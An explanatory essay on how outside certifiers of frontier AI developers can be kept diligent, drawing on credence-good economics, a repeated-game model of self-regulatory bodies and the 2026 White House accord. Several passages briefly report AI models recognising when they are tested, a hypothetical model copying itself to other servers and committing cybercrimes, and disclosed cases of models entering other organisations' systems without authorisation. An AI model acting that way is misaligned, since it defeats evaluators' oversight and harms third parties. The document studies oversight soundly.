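# Third-Party Certification of Frontier AI Developers When Diligence Is Hidden

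## What buyers cannot see: the developer's care and the certifier's diligence

In third-party certification of frontier AI developers, an outside body examines how a company builds, tests and protects its AI systems, then vouches for the company to people who cannot check for themselves. "Frontier" systems are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system no more than a year behind the best. Outside scrutiny is common for company accounts, consumer products and food, but for AI it is new and mostly voluntary. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

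Certification is meant to help because buyers cannot see how much care a developer takes. But buyers also cannot see how thoroughly the certifier checked. Much of the argument over how to organise certification, and whether governments should be involved, is about what could make developers take care and certifiers check thoroughly when buyers cannot see either.

### Who sees what

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy access to a frontier model to summarise patient records and check prescriptions. It has no staff who could judge the developer's security or testing, but it has a certificate that the developer follows its published safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the developer will test for and the protections it will then apply. This case is plausible because Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audits into public procurement, with particularly strong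 requirements in fields such as health and defence.

The four parties are the developer, the hospital as buyer, the certifier and the public regulator. The certifier is the outside body that checked the developer, and it may be called an auditor, evaluator or verifier. The regulator, if there is one, is a government agency with some authority over the developer, the certifier or both.

The developer sees the most, including the test results, the security logs and the minutes of the meeting where it decided to release the system. Its systems can still behave in ways it did not expect.

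The hospital sees the product, the developer's publications and the certificate. New models often come with a "system card", a report that mentions evaluation results but can give little detail on how they were reached, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The hospital's lawyers would struggle to learn the conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad finding.

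What the certifier sees depends on what the developer agrees to show. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed two sections of the same risk report by the developer Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with very different access for each. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the reviewers also had extensive other non-public data. Anthropic supplied internal data for this wider assessment over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but its redactions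 limited the detail METR could publish about the speed-up it had found. A certifier with good access may therefore know much that it cannot disclose.

A public regulator could have legal powers to demand what a certifier can only request, but in the United States the government has mostly relied on requests too. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and America found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. But Fortune (2026) reported that taking part in a White House framework for vetting models before release would be voluntary, and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Such a check cannot reassure a hospital, which has no way to learn what it covers.

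### Hidden effort, twice over

It costs a developer money to guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, to test for weeks instead of days, and to monitor the model after release. These precautions also delay sales, and buyers cannot see any of them in a product demonstration. Economists use "hidden effort" for costly care that the party relying on it cannot observe, and "moral hazard" for the temptation to skimp on it. A developer commits a violation when it fails to take the care it claims to take; economists use the harsher word "fraud" in their models.

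Outsiders cannot easily tell how often developers skimp on care, though insiders sometimes speak about it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). This is one well-placed person's judgement rather than a count of violations, and it gives a hospital little to act on.

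The certifier's diligence, meaning its effort in looking for violations, is hidden in the same way. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release. It narrowed its assessment and then got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. NPR took these figures from SecureBio's own disclosure. Without that disclosure, readers of SecureBio's results could not easily have learned how much time it had.

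Nothing in that episode suggests laziness, since OpenAI controlled the schedule. But unless somebody volunteers the facts, the hospital cannot tell whether a review was thorough, the developer cut it short, or an idle certifier did.

Hidden effort differs from hidden information, which is a fact that one party knows and another does not. A certifier's disposition to be strict or lax is hidden information, while whether it read the security logs this year is hidden effort. The two problems need different remedies. If some certifiers are lax by nature, the hospital needs a way to pick out the strict ones. If the problem is effort, picking well is not enough, because even a certifier of ordinary character will cut corners when it loses nothing by doing so. The economist Javier Núñez has modelled both situations. *A repeated game of self regulation* (Núñez Errázuriz, 2000) covers the one in which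 everybody's character is known and only the effort is hidden.

The two problems make each other worse. A careless developer can make much the same claims as a careful one while spending less. Brundage and colleagues warn that the market then tends towards adverse selection, in which careful sellers lose business because buyers cannot identify them.

What the certificate covers also matters. Some evaluators test a model's behaviour by giving it questions or scenarios and studying its responses. Others check a company's practices, such as who can access the weights and who can stop a release. The hospital could repeat a little of the behavioural testing by running old prescriptions through the model and counting mistakes, but it could not repeat any of the checks on company practices, which are what its certificate covers.

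Good test results for a model do not show that its developer is careful. A model can answer every test question impeccably while its weights sit on a badly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from such a part an "abstraction error", and they point out that a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it to customers. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes behavioural tests less informative. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Partly for these reasons, interest has shifted towards developers' practices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could assess training processes as well as finished models.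 SE Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and doubts that it amounts to much. The shift makes sense, but it makes certification depend more on things buyers cannot check for themselves.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Economists call products "credence goods" when buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. The term goes back to Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973. Car repairs are the standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews field experiments that measured how far sellers exploit this. In one, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some.

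That rate is not evidence about AI developers. The dentists oversold, whereas the fear about AI is that developers supply too little, like a mechanic who replaces a gasket when the whole cooler is broken. The study is still relevant because of the method it required. The researchers could catch the dentists only because they already knew the true state of the patient's teeth, and no hospital knows that much about a developer's security.

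Credence goods do not always lead to cheating. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer recount, gives conditions under which prices alone keep experts honest. One condition is that either the buyer can verify which service the expert provided or the expert is liable for leaving the problem unsolved. The hospital cannot verify how much testing took place. Liability may help with ordinary errors, but it is much weaker for the largest harms. The hospital also relies on two credence goods at once, since it can judge the certifier's work no better than the developer's.

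Buyers may learn little from a year in which no violation comes to light. Núñez Errázuriz points out that in self-regulating industries, a lack of exposure, meaning that buyers have learned of no violation, may not mean that there was none.

An example with invented figures shows how little a buyer may learn from a clean public record. Suppose a careful developer commits a serious violation in one year out of 20, and a careless developer in one year out of two. A diligent certifier finds 80% of violations and a lax one finds 10%. A quarter of the violations found become public, and the public has no other way to learn of them. With a careful developer and a diligent certifier, the yearly chance of exposure is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 1%. With a careless developer and a lax certifier, it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1.25%. A hospital that initially thought these two pairs equally likely would, after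 ten years with no public violation, put the probability that it is dealing with the careful developer and diligent certifier at about 51%.

A careless developer paired with a diligent certifier would stand out, at 10% a year. A certifier that looks hard at a bad developer therefore ends up with the worst public record, which gives certifiers little encouragement to look.

### Some vocabulary from game theory

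Economists call a party that relies on another's work a *principal*, and the party doing that work an *agent*. The principal cannot fully watch the agent's effort. The hospital is a principal, and the developer and the certifier are both its agents.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. If hospitals expect every certificate to be worthless and pay little as a result, a certifier gains nothing by working harder, and if certifiers do not work, hospitals are right to pay little. Everyone might prefer that certifiers be diligent and hospitals pay more for certificates, but no party can bring this about by changing first.

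In a *repeated game*, the same parties meet again and again and can respond to what happened before. The hospital decides every year whether to keep relying on a certifier, and can drop that certifier after a scandal.

The strength of that threat depends on the *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's income is worth today. At δ = 0.9, a certifier values $3 million of next year's fees at $2.7 million now, so it would not give them up to save $2 million on this year's review. At δ = 0.5, it values them at $1.5 million, so it would give them up for the same saving.

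Buyers cannot watch the certifier work, but they can leave when something goes wrong. The standard hope for private certification is that a certifier that cares enough about its future income will work diligently to keep their business.

### Where the textbook fits AI badly

That hope assumes that the person who gets hurt is the customer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates product accidents, whose victims are customers, from non-product accidents, whose victims are third parties. If the model suggests a wrong dose, the hospital faces angry patients and perhaps a lawsuit, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such errors. If thieves copy the weights because the developer skimped on security, and use the copy to attack a power company, the hospital may lose nothing. Trout also gives an example with no customer, in which a model still in testing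 copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, surveys the economic theory of accidents and finds that market forces do a fair amount to encourage care when the victims are customers, but that much more depends on legal liability when they are strangers. This seems the most serious of the mismatches. Even a hospital that read every certificate closely and rejected every lax certifier would be protecting its own interests, so it would have little reason to pay a certifier to examine weight security thoroughly, beyond whatever also protects its patients' records.

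Only a few companies build frontier models, so a hospital that learns of a violation may have nowhere better to go. In some economic models in Trout's survey, firms behave more like monopolists when their products are poor substitutes for each other, and they let care slip to protect profits. But the survey also includes a result that reputation disciplines firms less effectively when there are more competitors, so having few developers is not entirely bad. Certifiers are scarce as well. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Buyers who boycotted a careless one would give up a noticeable share of the available expertise.

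Lost sales also punish a developer only after the harm is done, and the threat of losing them works only if the developer expects to keep selling. If a company's model helps cause a disaster whose damages exceed the company's assets, the company can lose no more than those assets. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout thinks the largest technology companies could absorb a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that some smaller developers could not. Above that level, the state tends to become the insurer of last resort, and firms that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful.

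However, a firm that goes under also loses all its future profits. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which fear of ruin from an accident can push a firm to take more care than is efficient. In the same model, a firm takes less care than is efficient when its main fear is going broke from lack of profit. Trout sees frontier developers as caught in an "existential race" for market share, which sounds much more like the second case.

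### Positions and disputes

People who accept most of this still disagree about the remedy. Some would rely on private certification alone and trust buyers, insurers and reputation to discipline both developers and certifiers. Others want governments to license competing private verifiers, called independent verification organisations. A third group wants a public regulator to work alongside the private certifiers and examine them, the developers or both, an arrangement Núñez Errázuriz calls parallel regulation.

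Disputes over certification are partly about who should pick the certifier and who should pay it. They are also about whether an outsider can tell a diligent review from a nominal one. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four assurance levels to address this problem. The disputes also concern the history of other industries, which relied on private checkers long before AI developers did. In some of those industries, the government eventually stepped in.

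## A repeated game between a self-regulatory body and its buyers

Núñez Errázuriz modelled when a certifier's concern for next year's income is enough to make it work hard this year. The certifier in his model is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which an industry sets up and funds to make rules for its members and check that they comply. In his earlier models, where buyers did not know whether an SRO was strict or lax by disposition, most equilibria had no diligence. He wanted to know whether dealing with the same buyers year after year would make an SRO more diligent.

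Frontier AI has no full SRO yet, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six companies will hire auditors, goes partway towards one. The companies signed it on 29 September 2026 and also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The model applies to an outside auditor almost as well as to an industry body, because it only requires an organisation that looks for violations and earns more while buyers trust it.

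### How the developer decides

The SRO has one member, which for present purposes is an AI developer. Each year the developer picks a level of violation, x, measured by what it gains from it, such as the money it saves by skipping security work. The SRO picks its diligence, y. It discovers the violation with probability p(x, y) and then imposes a penalty T, which might be a fine or a suspension. The developer chooses x to maximise

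x − p(x, y)T

The developer knows how diligent the SRO is before it chooses the size of its violation, x. It increases x until a further small increase would add as much to the expected penalty as to its gain. This happens when px·T = 1, where px is the rate at which the chance of discovery rises with x and T is the penalty. This point is a maximum only if pxx is positive, meaning that each further increase in x adds more to the chance of discovery than the last. Núñez Errázuriz also assumes that diligence makes the chance of discovery rise faster with x, so the developer chooses a smaller violation when the SRO is more diligent.

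The SRO penalizes its member privately. A diligent SRO can thus protect the hospital described in the last section without telling it anything, because the developer skimps less when it expects a thorough check.

### Why the SRO hides what it finds

Buyers see only whether a violation has become public (an exposure), not x or y. Until an exposure, they buy freely and the SRO earns πH a year. From the year after an exposure, they turn to substitutes and the SRO earns πL a year forever. The difference, πH − πL, is the yearly premium the SRO earns from being trusted.

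Suppose the SRO has just found a violation. If it discloses, it earns πL every year from next year on. If it keeps quiet, the finding leaks with probability γ, which leaves the SRO in the same position as if it had disclosed. If the finding doesn't leak, the SRO earns πH for at least one more year, and after that it can always earn at least πL by no longer spending money on diligence. Keeping quiet is therefore better whenever a leak is less than certain, by at least (1 − γ)δ(πH − πL), where δ is the discount factor. With a premium πH − πL of 100, δ at 0.9 and γ at 0.2, that comes to 72. Núñez Errázuriz concludes that cover-up is always optimal.

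The buyers in this game are not foolish to treat a confession as harshly as a leak, because going easier on an SRO that confesses would not make it more diligent. An SRO will confess only if the penalty for confessing is lighter than the expected penalty from risking a leak. Once that lighter penalty is available, the SRO has less to lose from a discovered violation, and fear of that loss was its only reason to deter violations.

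### How much diligence the premium can buy

Suppose the SRO can choose high or low diligence, and high diligence costs c more per year. How large can c be before the SRO prefers low diligence?

If buyers could observe the SRO's diligence, a lax year would save it c but lose it the premium from the next year on. It would choose high diligence as long as c is below δ(πH − πL). An SRO that cares about its future would therefore spend nearly all of its premium on diligence if it had to. With a premium of 100 and δ at 0.9, for example, it would spend up to 90.

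When buyers see only exposures, the SRO has to compare two streams of income, each of which ends at an uncertain date. Write ph for the chance that it discovers a violation in a given year under high diligence, and pl for the chance under low diligence. Both figures already allow for the developer's response. The SRO never discloses, so the yearly chance of exposure is γph if it is diligent and γpl if it is lax. A stream that pays a fixed amount each year, and stops after any year with probability q, is worth that amount divided by 1 − δ(1 − q). Counting only income above πL, the two streams are therefore worth

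diligent: (πH − πL − c) / [1 − δ(1 − γph)]

lax: (πH − πL) / [1 − δ(1 − γpl)]

The diligent SRO earns less each year but expects to earn it for longer. Its stream is worth more when

c < (πH − πL) · γδ(pl − ph) / [1 − δ(1 − γpl)]

This is the central result of the model. For example, let the premium be 100 and δ be 0.9 again, and suppose that a lax SRO discovers a violation in 50% of years and a diligent one in 30%. With γ at 0.2, the lax stream is worth 526. The diligent stream is worth 584 if diligence costs 10, so the SRO chooses to be diligent, but only 519 if diligence costs 20, so it chooses to be lax. The table gives the highest cost at which the SRO still chooses diligence.

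| What buyers can observe | Yearly chance of exposure if diligent | Yearly chance of exposure if lax | Limit on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligence itself | n/a | n/a | 90 |
| Exposures, γ = 1 | 30% | 50% | 32.7 |
| Exposures, γ = 0.6 | 18% | 30% | 29.2 |
| Exposures, γ = 0.2 | 6% | 10% | 18.9 |
| Exposures, γ = 0.05 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.3 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is informative. Additional leaks raise the limit much more when leaks are rare than when they are common. Raising γ from 0.05 to 0.2 adds more than 11 to the limit, while raising it from 0.6 to 1 adds less than 4.

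The limit stays far below 90 even when every discovery leaks, because a leak reveals a violation and buyers want to know about diligence. In the example, a diligent SRO still has a violation to hide in 30% of years, and a lax one has nothing to hide in half of them. If a lax SRO always discovered a violation, the limit at γ = 1 would rise from 32.7 to 63. If instead a diligent SRO never discovered one, because it had deterred them all, the limit would rise to 81.8. Exposure would show buyers exactly whether the SRO had been diligent only if both were true, and the limit would then return to 90. With these figures, the diligent SRO's discoveries lower the limit more than the lax SRO's years without one. A lax SRO will probably suffer an exposure before long anyway, but a diligent SRO that expects the same has little reason to stay diligent.

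The SRO would prefer leaks to be more common. If its diligence costs 10 and γ = 0.05, buyers can work out that diligence is unprofitable, so they expect none and pay πL from the start. At γ = 0.2, the same SRO could be diligent and earn the premium. Núñez Errázuriz suggests that it might open its books or give a third party easy access to its records. A public regulator that inspects its files would have a similar effect. But an SRO that opens its books voluntarily will want to close them once they contain something bad, and he considers it an open empirical question whether a promise to keep them open is credible.

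### Looking harder and finding less

The condition on c can hold only if pl is above ph, which means the SRO must discover violations less often when it looks harder for them. This sounds backwards, and the model's conclusions are pessimistic largely because of it.

Diligence makes any given violation easier to find, but it also leads the developer to commit a smaller one. If the developer responds strongly, the SRO finds less because there is less to find. If the developer hardly responds, the extra work mostly produces more findings, each of which might leak, so the SRO would spend more on diligence and end up with a worse public record.

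A strong response is not guaranteed. Two formulas for p, neither from the paper, show how much this depends on the details. In both, a, b and k are positive constants.

In the first case, the probability of discovery is p = ax²y, where x is the size of the violation and y is the SRO's diligence. The developer's best choice is x = 1/(2aTy), so doubling diligence halves the violation. Substituting this gives p = 1/(4aT²y), which falls as y rises. To cut the probability of discovery from 50% to 30%, the SRO needs two-thirds more diligence, which shrinks the violation by 40%. An SRO that cares enough about exposure therefore has good reason to be more diligent.

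Even in this favorable case, if there is a largest possible violation, an SRO that investigates nothing finds nothing that could leak, so p is zero when y is exactly zero. The formula therefore rewards diligence only if the SRO cannot remain completely uninformed, perhaps because it receives unsolicited complaints. The 50% figure for a lax SRO in the worked example makes the same assumption.

Now take p = ax²/2 + by + kxy. The term by stands for findings that turn up whenever somebody looks, however careful the developer is: a missing signature, say, or a log that nobody kept. The developer chooses x = (1/T − ky)/a, and the chance of discovery becomes

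p = 1/(2aT²) + by − k²y²/(2a)

At low levels of diligence, the chance of discovering a violation rises as the SRO does more. With a, k and T set to 1 and b to 0.2, an SRO that does nothing discovers a violation half the time. If it raises y to 0.2, the violation shrinks by a fifth, but the chance of discovery rises to 52%. That chance does not drop below 50% until y passes 0.4, and it reaches 30% only at about 0.86, when the developer has almost stopped cheating. A little diligence therefore takes effort and also increases the SRO's risk of exposure, so the SRO does not start looking. A single large increase in diligence could still be worthwhile if it took little enough effort. But if k is no greater than 2abT, even a large increase does not help, because the chance of discovery never falls below its starting level.

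Reputation can also work through hidden dispositions, but then diligent bodies must find more problems, not fewer. In *Does self-regulation work?*, Lima and Núñez (2015) had Chilean students play organisations that could disclose or cover up their members' poor service, while a public guessed whether each organisation was vigilant or lax. When the players knew that vigilant organisations detected more, 88% of organisations with something to disclose did so, compared with 35% when they knew that vigilant organisations detected less. An SRO can gain credit for a disclosure only if diligent bodies find more, and it can gain from quiet deterrence only if they find less. For any given pair of diligence levels, it can therefore gain in at most one of these ways.

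### Punishing the unlucky

The harshest threat buyers can make is never to forgive, but a hospital would probably not still refuse a certificate because of something that happened 20 years ago. In a second version of the model, Núñez Errázuriz lets the punishment last P years, after which buyers pay the full amount again, perhaps because they have forgotten or don't want to go without the product any longer.

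Shorter punishments mean less diligence. In the worked example with γ at 0.2, the limit on c is 18.9 if punishment is permanent, 14.8 if it lasts ten years, 7.8 if it lasts three years, and 3.3 if it lasts one year. Shortening punishment from permanent to three years lowers the limit about as much as cutting the leak probability from 0.2 to 0.05.

The second version also lets the SRO choose any level of diligence instead of one of two. The more buyers pay it in good years, the more it has to lose and the harder it works. But each further bit of diligence costs more than the last, so raising its pay eventually adds little diligence. Buyers will not pay more than the reduction in violations is worth to them.

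Buyers in this game have to carry out the punishment, unlike players in most textbook repeated games, where the threat is enough. A diligent SRO with a 6% yearly risk of exposure has a 46% chance of at least one exposure within ten years. Buyers know the SRO did its job, since they can work out that diligence was in its interest, but they still punish it after an exposure.

A similar puzzle appears in a well-known model of cartels from Green and Porter's (1984) *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Firms agree to hold back output to keep the price high. No firm can see what the others produce, but all of them see the market price, which may fall because a firm overproduced or because demand was weak. When the price drops below an agreed trigger, the firms enter a price war, returning to ordinary competition for a fixed time before the cartel resumes. In equilibrium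 no firm overproduces, and they all know it, so price wars break out only when demand is weak. The firms fight them anyway, because overproducing would be profitable without the threat of a price war. Green and Porter think American railways in the 1880s may have behaved like this. With figures close to Porter's estimates for rail freight, a price war would break out about once a year and last ten weeks.

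Firms in the cartel take part in a punishment that nobody deserves because each does best by competing while the others compete. In the SRO's case, buyers pay little during the punishment because the SRO isn't checking, and the SRO has no reason to check while buyers pay little.

This works only if the hospitals all switch together. Green and Porter remark that the firms in their scheme must coordinate so closely that an explicit agreement seems the natural explanation. Hospitals have no such agreement about AI certificates. A hospital that expects the others to carry on as before has no reason to drop a certifier it believes is diligent. If they all reason this way, none of them punishes the certifier, so it has nothing to fear. This seems a bigger weakness in the model than the assumption of perfect memory, because it applies even if buyers remember everything.

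### Waiting for more evidence

Buyers could judge more fairly by waiting for several years of evidence. The idea comes from Radner's *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (1985), in which an employer sees whether each task succeeds but not how hard the worker tried. The employer counts successes over a review phase of fixed length and allows a margin for bad luck. A worker who passes starts a new review, while one who fails enters a penalty phase in which both sides fall back on the poor arrangement they would have had in a single encounter. Radner proves that this scheme can bring both sides as close as they like to the best possible outcome, provided they care enough about the future.

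Núñez Errázuriz adapts the scheme by having buyers count exposures and punish the SRO only if the count exceeds what they would expect from a diligent one, plus a margin for error. But exposures are rare. Suppose buyers in the worked example, with γ at 0.2, look back over ten years and punish an SRO that has had two or more. A diligent SRO fails this review 12% of the time, and a lax one fails it only 26% of the time. Núñez Errázuriz notes that the usual statistical test makes sense only when buyers expect more than five exposures in a review. At 6% a year, the review would have to cover over 83 years, and even if every discovery leaked, it would have to cover about 17.

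Long reviews also encourage odd behaviour. Radner points out that a worker who has already met the quota can coast until the review ends, and one who has fallen hopelessly behind may as well give up. An SRO would face the same temptations. If it suffered an exposure early in a review but could still pass, it would have to be extra careful for the rest of the review. Sensible buyers should therefore pay more for its certificates just after a scandal, which Núñez Errázuriz thinks contradicts both intuition and the evidence. He prefers the simple version, in which an SRO fails after one exposure.

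Radner suggested repairs, such as making the penalty phase longer the further a worker falls short. Later theoretical work is less favorable to reviews in general. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) study review strategies in which a principal or mediator observes performance privately, which should be where reviews help most. Under a technical condition on how well the signals distinguish different deviations, they find the gains "small", meaning that as the parties become more patient, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same order as it does without reviews.

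### Five obstacles

The game has an equilibrium in which the SRO does no diligence and the developer violates the rules as much as it likes. Buyers expect no diligence and pay πL whatever happens, so the SRO gains nothing from doing any. This equilibrium exists for all values of c, γ and δ, even when the SRO is patient, diligence costs little, leaks are frequent and the developer responds strongly to checks. When the conditions for the diligent equilibrium hold, both equilibria exist, and the model does not determine which one the parties reach.

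This is the last of the five obstacles to a diligent SRO that Núñez Errázuriz identifies. The figures below again use the worked example with γ = 0.2.

1. The SRO must care enough about future income. If δ were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the limit on c would fall from 18.9 to 3.6.
2. Diligence must cost sufficiently less than the premium. In the example it has to cost less than a fifth of it.
3. Violations must become public against the SRO's wishes, and often enough. If nothing ever leaks, the limit is zero.
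4. Diligence must reduce the chance of exposure by enough. If a diligent SRO discovered violations in 40% of years instead of 30%, the limit would halve to 9.5.
5. Even when the other four conditions hold, zero diligence remains an equilibrium.

Only the first two are familiar from ordinary repeated games. The other three arise because buyers cannot see what the SRO does. Núñez Errázuriz adds that the existence of self-regulation in many industries does not show that it works there.

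### What the symbols stand for in frontier AI

| Symbol | Counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| x, violation | Testing, security or monitoring that the developer claims to do and skips |
| y, diligence | Specialist hours, and how much of the developer's records the certifier really reads |
| p, discovery | The chance that the certifier finds the lapse, which also depends on access |
| T, penalty | A withheld certificate, a bad report to the board, or expulsion from an industry body |
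| γ, leak probability | The chance that a finding the certifier would like to bury becomes public |
| πH − πL, premium | Fees that depend on trust in the certificate and, for an industry body, its members' sales |
| c, cost of diligence | Extra weeks of review, plus any clients who leave for an easier certifier |
| δ, discount factor | How much the certifier values next year's income, given that the field may change completely |
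| P, punishment | How long buyers remember a scandal |

The premium could be large. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies and government agencies would rely on credible audits instead of trying to evaluate developers themselves, and that an audited developer would stand out in competitive procurement. But most of that gain would go to the developer. An industry body that acts for its members might take all of their sales into account when it decides how hard to look. An outside auditor has only its fees at stake, so its premium is smaller, though reading the same security logs takes no less work.

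The penalty looks weak at present. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal force. An auditor that finds a lapse can report it to a committee of the developer's own board and can threaten to resign. In the formula p = ax²y, halving T doubles the violation the developer chooses and makes discovery four times as likely. So a certifier with little power over its client is less able to prevent violations and has more of them to hide.

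The discount factor is harder to guess. A nonprofit that exists only to do evaluations may care a great deal about its standing in ten years, but a club of developers may not if Trout is right that they are in an "existential race" for market share.

The model assumes that the member knows how closely the SRO is looking. This fits AI well, because a developer that grants the access and sets the timetable almost certainly knows. But the developer's control conflicts with another of the model's assumptions, that the SRO alone chooses y. OpenAI, for example, decided how many days SecureBio had to evaluate Astra. No premium can make a certifier spend more time on an evaluation than its client allows.

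Other assumptions are less realistic. The model has a single SRO with a single member. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord neither sets up a common auditor nor specifies one method of testing, so six companies may end up with six certifiers and six sets of standards. Stan reports that the companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, which may make their practices more alike. Suppose they shared one SRO, and each company's exposures were independent and as likely as in the worked example with γ at 0.2. The yearly chance of at least one exposure would be 31% under a diligent SRO and 47% under a lax one. Buyers who lost faith after any single scandal would therefore punish a diligent SRO about every three years. A company that cheated would keep all the savings, while the other five would bear most of the damage to the shared reputation.

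Núñez Errázuriz also assumes that the member has no reputation of its own, such as an employee whom customers never meet, or a British family doctor whose patients have little say in who treats them. Frontier developers are well known, and some disclose their own failures. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents too. This does not contradict the cover-up result, which is about what the certifier does, and a company may well disclose sooner when outsiders could discover the incident. But because a developer has its own reputation, exposure hurts it directly, in addition to T, which should make it more careful than the model predicts. It also gives the developer more reason to want a silent certifier. *Can self regulation work?*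 (Núñez Errázuriz, 2007) shows that members may then succeed in bribing the SRO to cover up.

The model's most important assumption is probably that buyers respond to an exposure by turning to substitutes. A hospital has few developers to choose from, has little to gain by leaving over a harm to strangers, and may have built its record system around one developer's model. Any reluctance to leave directly reduces the premium. If the SRO lost only a fifth as much from an exposure as the worked example assumes, the limit on c at γ = 0.2 would fall from 18.9 to 3.8.

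## The case for private certification without a public regulator

Defenders of private certification can admit that hospitals are slow to leave a careless developer, because their case only requires the industry's own arrangements to work better than a government agency would. They have several reasons to think an agency would do badly.

### Why leave it to the industry

Developers know how their systems work, which tests catch real problems and which precautions are for show. A government agency would have to learn most of this from the companies it regulates. Núñez Errázuriz counts avoiding this information gap as an advantage of self-regulation. He also remarks that self-regulation is regulatory capture by definition, since the overseer belongs to the firms it oversees.

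A private body can pay researchers roughly what developers pay them, which few civil services can. It can also rewrite a testing standard within weeks if a new model makes it obsolete, while an agency usually has to propose a rule, take comments and defend the rule in court. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University Law School, argues that this process has become harder for American agencies. Congress is slow and divided. Courts mostly no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and companies can insist on more procedure before an agency penalises them. Federal AI policy changes with the president, and the states pass mandates that don't match. The article concludes that industry bodies will do much of the governing of American AI in the near term. This conclusion rests partly on agencies being weak, so it applies less to countries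 where they are strong.

Government review can also be political. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, as Newsday (2026) reported. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who attributed the delay to industry pushback. The decision to shorten the review was not purely technical. But if McDonogh is right, the pressure came from the industry, which could presumably also influence a private certifier that it pays.

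Economists can say the most about the argument from reputation. If one company's model helps to shut down a power grid, few voters will ask which company it was. Legislators may restrict all AI developers, and hospitals may stop using AI. Because each developer can be hurt by the others' carelessness, each has a reason to fund a body that checks on them, much as the operators of American nuclear plants review one another.

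### What the companies have agreed to

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the closest practical example of private certification without a public regulator. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page document, as did OpenAI's president. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, with particular attention to hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the company's board will receive all the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

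According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it plans to read its server logs once a month, an auditor can truthfully confirm that it does, even though a theft might take only an afternoon. The standards that the companies have agreed to set together may eventually close this gap.

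Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord sets no penalties. It also contains no promise to publish the auditors' reports, which go to the board committee, so the hospital may never learn whether its supplier did well or badly. Trump called the accord morally binding. The companies said they would carry out the controls whether or not the law required them, and that it may one day make sense to write the controls into law.

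OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with other leading developers on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compared to FINRA, the American regulator of brokers and investment firms. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that the three companies planned to go ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

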